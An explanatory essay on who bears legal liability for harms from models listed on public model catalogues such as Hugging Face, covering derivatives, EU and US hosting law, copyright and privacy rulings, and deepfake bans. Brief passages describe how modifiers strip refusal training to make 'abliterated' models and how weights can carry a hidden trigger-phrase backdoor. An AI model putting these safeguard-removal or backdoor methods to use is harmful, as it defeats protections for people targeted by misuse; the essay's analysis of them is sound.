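# Who answers for harms from models listed in a public model catalogue

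## What a model catalogue is and who is involved

A model catalogue, or model hub, is a public website that lists AI models and offers them for download. The largest is Hugging Face, run by a New York company of the same name. Civitai specialises in models that generate images, the Chinese company Alibaba runs ModelScope, and some governments keep catalogues of their own. The company or public body that runs a catalogue is its host. Companies, universities and hobbyists make and upload most of the models, and many uploads are altered versions of somebody else's model.

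Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, trace model catalogues back to the code-sharing sites SourceForge, which opened in 1999, and GitHub, which followed in 2008. The catalogues inherited the practice of freely copying and altering other people's work, along with the difficulty of assigning blame. By the time a listed model hurts someone, half a dozen people may have handled it, often without knowing of one another, and a court or regulator has to decide which of them should answer for the harm.

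### What a visitor downloads

The main item is the weights, a file of numbers (often billions of them) that the developer produced by training the model on examples. A program combines these numbers with whatever a person types to produce text, a picture or a prediction. Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline on their own machine, without asking anyone. People have to run a model to find out what it will do, because nobody can tell by looking through the numbers.

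A listing may also include code, some of which runs on the downloader's computer when the model loads. It may also have a model card, a page where the uploader explains what the model is for and where it fails. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected every public model on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026 and found a card for only 66.4% of them, without checking what the cards said. A year earlier, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, measured the cards and found a median length of about 238 words and a minimum of 11 characters.

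Some models are gated, which means a visitor must identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading them. Visitors can download the rest with a click.

### How one model becomes many

A base model is the version that its original developer released. Any model made from it is a derivative, and the person or firm that makes the derivative is a modifier. Modifiers can make derivatives in several ways, all far cheaper than training a model from scratch.

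Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its existing numbers. An adapter leaves the base model unchanged and adds a small file of corrections. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 16.8 million in all. The most common type of adapter stores two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the big one. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original, so an adapter that makes an image model draw one particular person can be small enough to email.

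Merging combines the numerical weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. It works only between related models, because averaging unrelated ones produces nonsense. *Model Merging* (2026) used 27 models from Hugging Face, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Compression, which specialists call quantization, stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to 4, so it can run on a laptop instead of a specialised machine.

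Modifiers can also edit the weights directly. Developers usually train a model to decline certain requests. A modifier can compare the model's internal activity when it declines and when it complies, then cancel the difference. Uploaders often tag the resulting refusal-removed model "abliterated" or "uncensored". Fine-tuning on examples of compliance has much the same effect.

These steps can be repeated on models that have already been modified. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen compressed. Only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own, yet the tree contained 146 derivatives over five generations. The record of which model came from which is called lineage. Terms of use do not reliably pass from a model to its derivatives. Across 1.86 million models, the same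 researchers found licences drifting from restrictive to permissive, at times in conflict with the terms of the upstream model.

People who modify or republish other developers' models now matter as much as the famous laboratories. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to its internal download logs for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that republishes models in compressed form, received 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The researchers had to choose whether to credit downloads of an altered model to the modifier or to the developer of the base model, and they called both choices valid. The same choice arises in liability law over who is to blame for harm.

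### A download and a hosted app

Many catalogues also let visitors use a model through a web page, without downloading anything. These hosted apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, run the model on the catalogue's own servers. The host can log what people ask for, block some requests, or switch the app off for everyone. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the host cannot control or see how that person uses them.

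In an early case from 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board. Kilcher ran the model on that board, where it posted over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale recount that visitors could download it with one click or try it in the site's "playground". Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to let the model stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the playground and one-click deployment. These changes would have kept out casual visitors but left the file available to anyone with some skill. In the end the staff blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the staff had no content policy to apply.

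Blocking access was a takedown, in which the host removes a listing. This stops new downloads from that page but leaves existing copies untouched. A recall, in which copies already in use are returned, disabled or replaced, is far harder, and no host has a direct way to do it for downloaded weights. Some copies will also be mirrors, which are duplicates on another account or site.

### Scale, and Nvidia's purchase

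On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote that the catalogue had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, with over 18 million users and 200,000 companies. Huang rounded down, and the actual number of datasets was about twice his figure. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted 3,030,698 public models, 1,028,533 datasets and 1,461,709 applications (which Hugging Face calls Spaces) as of the day before the announcement. The catalogue had just under 1.9 million models in the summer of 2025, so the number of models grew by about 60% in a year.

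Most listed models are rarely downloaded. Longpre and colleagues found that fewer than half had reached 200 downloads, and that those models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. About half of all downloads came from the 2,875 models that had at some point made the weekly top 200. A host could therefore have people examine the models that account for half its downloads. But even a single download can do harm if, for example, the model is an adapter that produces fake nudes of one woman.

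Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) that completion was still due in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval, with about $11.9 billion going to shareholders and up to $1 billion set aside to retain staff. In October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, summarised a Reuters report that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals. Hugging Face had reportedly guarded its independence until recently, and Nusca (2026) recalls in *It's official* that it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because the stake would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder.

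Huang promises that the catalogue will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's hardware. The change of owner still matters for responsibility, because once the deal closes a single corporate group would both run the catalogue and develop some of what it lists. Huang says Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. In the Axios article *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says Nvidia would see which models are gaining ground weeks before the technology press does. That would make it harder for Nvidia, as the host, to claim it didn't know a model was popular.

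### The people in the chain

Seven roles recur. The original developer trains and releases the base model. The modifier makes a derivative. The uploader puts a file on the catalogue, and need not have made or changed it. The host lists the file. The app builder turns the model into a product or service, the user gives it instructions, and the injured person suffers the harm, often without having used the model or the product. One person can fill several roles. For example, a hobbyist might modify a model, upload it and build an app on it. EU law has a separate category, the provider, for anyone who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. An original developer, modifier or app builder may be a provider.

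The people in these roles tend to hold each other responsible. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that 1,012 of about two million model cards mention the EU's AI Act. In 955 of them, the owner made a claim about compliance or who is responsible for it. Some owners said their own model complied, while others assigned responsibility to users or to the developer of the base model. Few explained how anyone had complied. Such a statement is easy to write, and it cannot bind someone who has not read it.

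### Three kinds of harm

Gorwa and Veale separate two problems that a listed model can pose. The first is that a model can contain content. Generative models sometimes memorise parts of their training material, or can reconstruct it closely, so a model file may in effect hold private records, a copyrighted book or the likeness of a real person. If that material is unlawful, the file is a problem even if nobody misuses it. The material is also hard to detect, because a host that opens the file sees only numbers and has to guess the right prompt to bring it out.

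Misuse, by contrast, occurs when a person chooses to do harm with a model, by producing threats, fraud or fake pornography in bulk. The file itself may be lawful. A general-purpose model is often enough, since a model that can write a crime novel can also write a blackmail letter. Removing every model that someone could misuse would therefore leave nothing in the catalogue.

A third problem, long familiar from software registries, is the defective or malicious file. The first person harmed is often the downloader, who did nothing wrong. Some older formats for storing weights can carry commands that run as soon as a program opens the file, so a download may steal passwords before the model produces any output. The weights themselves can also be altered so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. Other faults are accidental, such as careless compression that makes a medical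 model confuse doses.

The categories overlap. A model modified to stop refusing requests does what its modifier intended, but an app builder who expected ordinary safeguards would call it defective.

### One chain from release to injury

Later sections return to the following invented case. Alder, a company, releases Alder-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on a public catalogue. Alder has trained it to decline requests for threats, and the licence forbids using it for harassment. A hobbyist removes the refusal behaviour and uploads the result to the same catalogue, tagged "abliterated", with a note saying that users bear all responsibility. Another user, the compressor, runs a script that shrinks popular models and posts a 4-gigabyte version with an automatically generated model card. An archivist mirrors that file on a second catalogue under a shorter name, without the card.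 Quill, a firm of three people, finds the mirror, likes that the model never refuses requests, and builds a letter-writing app on it, which it runs on rented servers. One of Quill's customers uses the app to write several hundred threatening messages to Dana, a former colleague. Dana needs medical treatment and moves house.

Two months before the first message, a visitor had reported the hobbyist's listing to the first catalogue and attached threats the model had written, but the host had not replied.

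| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | That people strip refusals from open models; nothing of this copy | Kept the weights private, gated them, or made the refusals harder to remove |
| The hobbyist | That the model would now write threats | Not published it, or gated it |
| The compressor | The name and tag of the model, if they looked | Made the script skip models with that tag |
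| The archivist | Where the file came from | Kept the card and the original name |
| First catalogue's host | What the visitor's report showed, about the hobbyist's listing only | Read the report, removed the listing, looked for derivatives |
| Second catalogue's host | Nothing beyond a file name | Asked for lineage before listing |
| Quill | That the model refused nothing; not who made it | Tested it, filtered requests, watched for bulk threats, closed the account |
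| The customer | Everything that mattered | Not sent the messages |
| Dana | Nothing until the messages came | Nothing beforehand |

The customer is plainly to blame, but may be anonymous or unable to pay, in which case Dana's lawyer will consider those who supplied the model. On most views, Quill is the next most responsible, since every request passed through its servers and only it could have stopped the messages midway. Alder had the most expertise and probably has the most money, but it lost control of the weights on the day it released them. The first host's responsibility is harder to judge. It had been warned, but about a different file from the one Quill used, and a takedown would have changed nothing if the archivist had already made the copy.

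Small changes to the facts would produce the other kinds of harm. If Alder-8B had memorised Dana's medical file from its training data and reproduced it for anyone who typed Dana's name, the unlawful material would have been in the weights from the start, and every later copy would probably contain it. If instead the compressor had hidden a password stealer in the 4-gigabyte file, Quill would have been the first victim, and the hobbyist's work on refusals would have played no part in the harm.

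## When a host is liable for a model someone else uploaded

The first catalogue's host had two months' warning about the hobbyist's model before Dana received a threat. How much that warning matters depends mostly on where Dana sues. In the EU, a host that ignores a good enough warning loses its legal protection, but in the United States it keeps that protection for most kinds of claim.

In EU law, hosting means storing user-supplied information at the user's request. A catalogue does this whenever it keeps weights that a user uploaded on its servers and hands out copies. A host has actual knowledge when it knows of a particular illegal item, not merely that some listings among three million must be illegal. Hosts often acquire this knowledge through a notice, which is a message that points out such an item.

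These ideas determine only whether a host has a defence. A host without one is liable only if another law makes it liable, such as negligence, copyright or data protection law. Dana's lawyers would also have to show that the listing led to the injury, which would be difficult because Quill took its copy of the model from a different catalogue.

### Notice and knowledge under the Digital Services Act

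The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's general law on online intermediaries. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what users store if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that would make the illegality apparent. A host that finds out keeps its exemption if it quickly removes the item or blocks access to it. Courts can order removal whatever the host knew.

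The exemption does not protect a host when the user who uploaded the model acts under the host's authority or control. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a court may have to decide whether Nvidia's models on the site still count as uploaded by someone else.

Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor stored files or look for illegal activity. Hugging Face can therefore leave most of its files unexamined without losing the exemption. Under Article 7, a host also doesn't lose the exemption by scanning voluntarily and in good faith, but it then knows about whatever the scan finds.

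Article 16 requires every host to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A proper notice gives the item's exact address and explains why it is illegal. It normally also includes the sender's name and email address and a statement of good faith. The notice counts as knowledge only of the item it identifies, and only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

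The visitor's report about the hobbyist's listing would probably not count. It included threats the model had written, but the visitor had asked for them and nobody had received them. They showed that the model could produce threats, which doesn't make the file illegal. A lawyer could argue that harassment by users does make it illegal, because the DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful in relation to an activity. That reading would also require hosts to remove many ordinary models. The answer would change if a law banned the model itself.

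The host still broke the law by staying silent. Article 16 of the DSA requires it to acknowledge a notice, decide on it promptly and carefully, and tell the sender the outcome. Regulators can fine a host up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches. Dana gains little from this, because only users of the service can claim compensation under Article 54, and Dana had never used the catalogue.

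Even a perfect notice about the hobbyist's listing would not have given the host knowledge of the compressor's 4-gigabyte version, which was at another address on the same site. Notices work best where the illegality is visible on the page, for example when an adapter is listed under a real woman's name with pornographic sample images.

Article 17 also requires a host that removes or restricts a file to tell the uploader why, including the facts, the law or site rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. If this rule had applied in 2022, Hugging Face would have struggled to write such a statement for GPT-4chan because it had no content policy to cite. Article 20 adds a free internal complaints system, which must stay open for at least six months after a decision. Complaints may not be decided by software alone. People whose notices the host rejected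 can also use the system. Small firms, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, are exempt from Article 20 but not from Articles 16 and 17.

The DSA's heaviest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale point out that catalogues tend to stay below that threshold, because models reach the public through a much smaller number of developers. GitHub claimed 11 to 12 million users in August 2023.

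### Section 230, premise by premise

American law protects hosts with far fewer conditions than European law does. *Code as Content* (Cheng, 2025), a study of platform liability for open source software, classes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as an unconditional shield and the European system as notice and takedown. Section 230, enacted in 1996, forbids courts to treat the provider of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The protection therefore has three premises, and a weights file fits some of them better than others.

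A catalogue easily qualifies as an interactive computer service, which is any service that gives multiple users access to a server.

The file must also be information from somebody else. Congress did not define "information", and a list of eight billion numbers is an unusual example, but courts have applied the section to software. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court used it to reject claims by people who had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app in Apple's App Store. That app was at least as much a tool as a model is, so the hobbyist's file would probably qualify as information.

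It is less certain whether the model comes wholly from somebody else. A host loses protection for material it helped to develop, and since *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) courts have taken that to mean contributing to what makes the material unlawful. Storing a model doesn't meet that test, but training one might. Gorwa and Veale describe a Hugging Face product, AutoTrain, that builds a model from a dataset the user uploads. If a user uploaded one woman's photographs, the host's own machines would make the adapter from them. The host would reply that it supplied a neutral tool and the user chose the photographs. Recommendations raise a similar doubt. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court treated TikTok's algorithmic recommendations as its own speech, and a plaintiff could argue the same about a catalogue's "trending" page. Other courts have declined to treat recommendations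 this way.

The last premise is that the claim treats the host as a publisher. Deciding what to list and what to remove is publishing, so the protection covers a claim that the host should have read the visitor's report and taken the model down. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the court held that the protection applies even after the host has been notified, reasoning that a host that faced liability after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about.

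A host can still be sued over its other conduct. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman whose former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her could sue over an employee's broken promise to remove them. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents could sue over the design of Snapchat's speed filter, because the claim didn't depend on anything a user had published. If the catalogue had promised Dana to delete the model and then forgotten, its position would be worse than if it had never answered, which gives hosts a reason not to answer.

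Section 230 does not shield hosts from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. For copyright, American hosts rely instead on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which has a notice and takedown system. Appeals courts disagree on whether a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's likeness counts as intellectual property. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited the exception to federal intellectual property rights, but the Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it can include state ones. A person whose likeness an adapter reproduces might therefore have a claim against the host in Philadelphia that a court in San Francisco would dismiss.

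### Whether a model contains what it was trained on

A notice about copyright or privacy is more likely to succeed than one about misuse if the unlawful material is already in the model file. Gorwa and Veale compare a model that has memorised a text to a compressed file. A host storing a pirated film would not be excused because visitors had to unzip it. They argue that if simple prompts can extract the text, the host should be liable on the usual terms, typically once it has failed to act on a notice. They cite research showing that GPT-J, the open model from which Kilcher made GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

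Two courts took up the question within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat. The regional court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025), which on its view means the weights hold a copy before anyone types a prompt. It also found that users had not needed deceptive prompts to get the lyrics, and it saw no need to settle how memorisation works in detail. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, but Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the judges applied this exception to the preparation of training data and not to the training of the model itself.

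The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image model Stable Diffusion. Part of the claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or distribute an infringing copy that someone else made. The High Court accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible, but rejected the claim because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty had argued that making the model involved copying its pictures, but the judge said this was not enough, in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

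The Munich and London rulings conflict in how they describe model weights, but they rested on different evidence. The Munich judges had lyrics that the model produced on request, while the London judge was deciding on "the specific facts" of a model that she found did not store the works. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the rulings as a direct contradiction, but an English court might well reach a different conclusion about a language model that recites a whole song.

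Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the exception for text and data mining by treating incidental memorisation as copying. The second objection is serious because developers can't reliably prevent all memorisation, and an exception that lets them gather data but not train on it would be of little use. The first is weaker because the model still outputs the song, even if nobody intended to copy it.

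Neither ruling is final. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. In England, the trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced a Court of Appeal hearing for November 2026. In July 2026 GEMA largely won a second case, against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". GEMA had alleged that Suno stored and used the songs in a way that made the results hard to tell from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). That judgment isn't final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de.

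None of these defendants was a catalogue, so we can only infer what the rulings mean for one. If the Munich view prevails, a site that stores such weights stores copies of the lyrics. Article 6 of the DSA still protects the site until it knows about them. GEMA could then send a notice with the address of the file, the lyrics and the prompt that produces them, and a member of staff could check it in a minute. Nobody can cut one song out of a weights file, so the host would have to remove the whole model. Many derivatives would probably contain the song too.

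If the London ruling stands, a similar model contains no infringing copy for the host to remove, and any infringement lies in what people do with the model. If Getty wins its appeal, open catalogues could face greater liability than closed services. Taylor Wessing (2026) observes that Stable Diffusion's weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them, whereas the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably escape liability. A distributor is liable only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that it is handling an infringing copy, so notices would matter in that case too.

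Personal data raises the same question more broadly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that language models store no personal data. On the Board's view, the version of Alder-8B that recites Dana's medical file contains Dana's data, and so does every copy that still recites it. The output need not match the original wording. Gorwa and Veale give the example of a model that assembles a person's biography from scattered sources. Copyright doesn't protect the facts in it, but European data protection law covers information about an identifiable person even if it is wrong.

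### Russmedia and an adapter of a named person

For personal data, the EU's highest court now requires more of hosts than notice and takedown. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a press release on the *Russmedia* ruling of 2 December 2025, reports that in August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advert offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number, on a Romanian marketplace site. Russmedia, the site's owner, removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but the next ruled for Russmedia on the grounds that it was merely a host.

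The EU court held that Russmedia, an online marketplace, was a controller under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone who determines why and how personal data is processed. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, describes the marketplace and the advertiser as joint controllers. Before publishing adverts, a marketplace in this position must identify those that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse the advert unless another GDPR exception applies. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying such adverts. The hosting exemption does not remove these duties.

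Suppose a user uploads an adapter trained on forty photographs of a named woman. Her name and the sample pictures on the page are plainly personal data. The weights probably are too, since their only function is to generate images of her. Whether the data is sensitive depends on the listing. Under the GDPR, ordinary photographs generally aren't sensitive, but information about a person's sex life is, and the court held that this includes false claims. An adapter advertised for pornography would fall under the ruling much more clearly than one advertised for portraits in the style of Rembrandt.

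The catalogue would also have to be a controller. The court found that Russmedia was one because its terms gave it broad rights to reuse adverts, it let people post anonymously, and it controlled how adverts were displayed. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, thinks any one of these may be enough, though she considers the point unsettled. Catalogues commonly allow pseudonyms and decide how listings are ranked and searched. A catalogue that claims few rights over uploads and carries no advertising could argue that it publishes them only for the uploader's purposes.

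Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *EU*, find little in it that would limit the reasoning to adverts. A commentary on LexBlog urges caution because the case involved a severe breach of privacy and sensitive data. The ruling also may not carry over to the DSA, because the court was interpreting its predecessor, the e-Commerce Directive. Taylor Wessing (2025) applies the result directly to the DSA, while Woods notes that the wording has changed and that the effect is unclear. Planning for the broad reading seems safer for a catalogue, at least for adapters that openly sexualise a real person.

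Complying would be hard. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users re-uploaded models that Civitai had deleted, under names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so a check of titles would miss them. The researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had compiled a spreadsheet of the deleted models with each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. A host could compare new uploads with that list to catch exact copies, but changing one number in the file would defeat the check. To find new adapters, the host would have to run each one and recognise the face.

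That comes close to the general monitoring that Article 8 of the DSA forbids governments from imposing. The court said the checks it requires are not general monitoring but, as Woods points out, didn't explain why. The duty to discourage copying fits a catalogue even less well, because people visit a catalogue to copy files. Gating sensitive adapters would partly address this, though refusing them would be simpler.

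### Whether a catalogue is a seller

An injured person could instead claim under product liability law, where the supplier of a defective product may have to pay even if it was not careless and did not know of the defect. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so Dana's treatment could qualify.

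An online platform is liable under the directive only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think it came from the platform itself or from a trader under its control. Even then, the platform avoids liability if it names a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

The first catalogue would avoid liability at a much earlier step, because the hobbyist isn't a trader and the download is free. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A site that sells models from many small developers under its own branding is more likely to be liable, particularly if it lets sellers use pseudonyms and can't identify them.

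American courts have disagreed about whether Amazon is liable for defective products that outside sellers list on its site. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a dog collar broke, and the lead recoiled and blinded a woman in one eye. Nobody could find the seller. An appeals panel held that Amazon was itself a seller under Pennsylvania law, and that Section 230 blocked claims about missing warnings in the listing but not claims about Amazon's part in the sale. The full court set that ruling aside, and the parties settled before Pennsylvania's highest court could answer the question. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California court held Amazon strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the parcel. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), where a toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control, the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon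 was not liable because it had never owned the product, even though it had stored and delivered it.

A catalogue resembles Amazon's warehouse in that it holds the file and delivers it. But Hugging Face takes no payment for an ordinary download and sets no price, so it would almost certainly avoid liability under the Texas test and probably under the Californian one. A catalogue that charged for downloads and kept a commission would struggle to avoid liability under the Californian test.

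Calling a catalogue a seller would also complicate the hosting rules. Gorwa and Veale consider whether it could be a "distributor" under the EU's AI Act, and warn that extending the term to online marketplaces would make product safety law conflict with the hosting exemption. A distributor has to check a product before supplying it, whereas a host may wait for a notice before acting.

### Speech or product

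These disputes rest on a disagreement about what a weights file is. Those who treat it as speech or code can point to *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which an American appeals court held that the constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights for similar reasons. They can also cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. If publishers had to guarantee what they print, they would print less, and a host with three million free files would have even more reason to delete anything doubtful.

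The counterargument is that people run model weights, whereas they read source code and mushroom guides. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. Even the *Winter* judges distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. They suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

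The argument for treating a model as a product is that Quill chose the mirrored file for what it would do, and its use hurt Dana, who had read nothing about it. Suppliers can also test a model for faults, while a bystander can do nothing beforehand. But product law compensates people for defects, and it is hard to say what counts as a defect in a general-purpose model that follows instructions. The hobbyist's version did exactly what its tag described. Cheng also objects that heavier duties on hosts could damage work far removed from the harm, because code on these sites is functional and other projects depend on it, unlike a typical social media post. Cheng wants lawmakers to start by asking who is best placed to prevent the harm.

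In a 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against a chatbot company, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed. That distinction is easier to make for an app than for weights alone, because the same set of numbers produces everything a model does.

Gorwa and Veale offer a more workable division for hosts. A catalogue can judge a model by its intended use, by misuse that has come to light, or by its potential uses. They compare these to liability based on intent, on knowledge, and on harm alone. Intended use is the easiest to judge, because uploaders often state it in the title or on the model card. Judging potential use takes expertise and testing, and a rule based on it would cover Alder-8B as well as the hobbyist's version. The password stealer is a much easier case than either model. If the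 compressor hides one in the 4-gigabyte file, the code has no lawful use for the person who downloads it, and a host that has received a clear notice should remove the file without having to settle any question about speech.

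## Laws that ban certain models or bind catalogues directly

The visitor's report about the hobbyist's model gave the first host no knowledge of anything illegal, because no law made the file itself illegal. Lawmakers have started to pass laws that do, nearly all about faked pictures. Some of these laws ban publishing a particular picture, whatever produced it. Others ban supplying a tool for producing such pictures, even if it has not produced one yet. California has gone further by limiting what a host may list in its catalogue.

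None of these laws would have helped Dana, because the threats she received were written. A better test case is the adapter trained on forty photographs of a named woman, here called Mira. In this hypothetical, the adapter's listing includes six fake explicit sample pictures of her.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the sample pictures

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must also accept removal requests from the people depicted, take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these removal duties.

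The duty applies to sites that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. Civitai, where users post galleries of pictures beside the models, easily fits this description. Hugging Face is a less obvious case because, although users upload nearly everything on it, the Act's examples of user-generated content are messages, videos, images, games and audio files. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could decide that models also count.

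A site like Civitai must therefore remove the six pictures within two days of Mira's request. Her lawyer could also argue that the site must remove the adapter. The Act borrows its definition of a visual depiction from an older statute on child pornography, and that definition includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". An adapter is stored data, and people convert it into pictures of Mira.

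The argument probably fails. Congress wrote that phrase for image files, each of which holds one picture. The adapter needs a base model and a prompt to produce pictures, which do not exist until someone requests them. The law also covers a fake only if a reasonable person viewing it could not tell it from an authentic picture, and nobody can view a file of weights that way. The argument might succeed against a model that had memorised a real intimate photograph and returned it on a simple prompt, since the file would then work much like a compressed copy. Otherwise, the adapter stays up and visitors can keep using it to make more pictures.

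### Systems that the AI Act bans

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law of July 2026, added two prohibitions on AI systems to Article 5 of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new wording. The first prohibition covers any AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it, subject to defences in national law. Both forbid placing such a system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms,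 whichever is lower).

On their own, these words would cover almost every capable image model, so a further paragraph narrows them. A supplier breaks the law if the system is intended to make this material. A supplier also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification to reach, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those safeguards have to reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people observe or report. A professional user breaks the law only by using the system to make this material. Retouching that leaves a person no more exposed than before doesn't count as manipulation.

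An app advertised as undressing anyone in a photograph is banned for its purpose alone. General-purpose image models are harder to judge, because the question is whether their safeguards are adequate. Suppose Alder also releases an open image model with a filter that checks every picture and blacks out nudity. Stable Diffusion had such a filter in 2022, and users could turn it off by changing a line of code. That change is hardly a significant technical modification, and a filter that anyone can delete is hard to call reliable.

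Alder would do better to remove explicit pictures from the training data, because users would then have to train the model further to get them, which looks like a significant modification. But if the same catalogue offers a ready-made adapter, the user only has to load one more file. The ban's reach into open image models will depend a good deal on whether regulators count loading that file as a significant modification. The duty to correct reported misuse is also awkward for open developers. Alder can publish a safer version of its weights, but it can't alter the copies people already have, whereas a company that runs a website can fix the site.

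Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from most of the AI Act, but not if they fall under Article 5. A "research only" label will not help much either, because the research exemption covers only systems developed specifically, and put into service solely, for scientific research and development.

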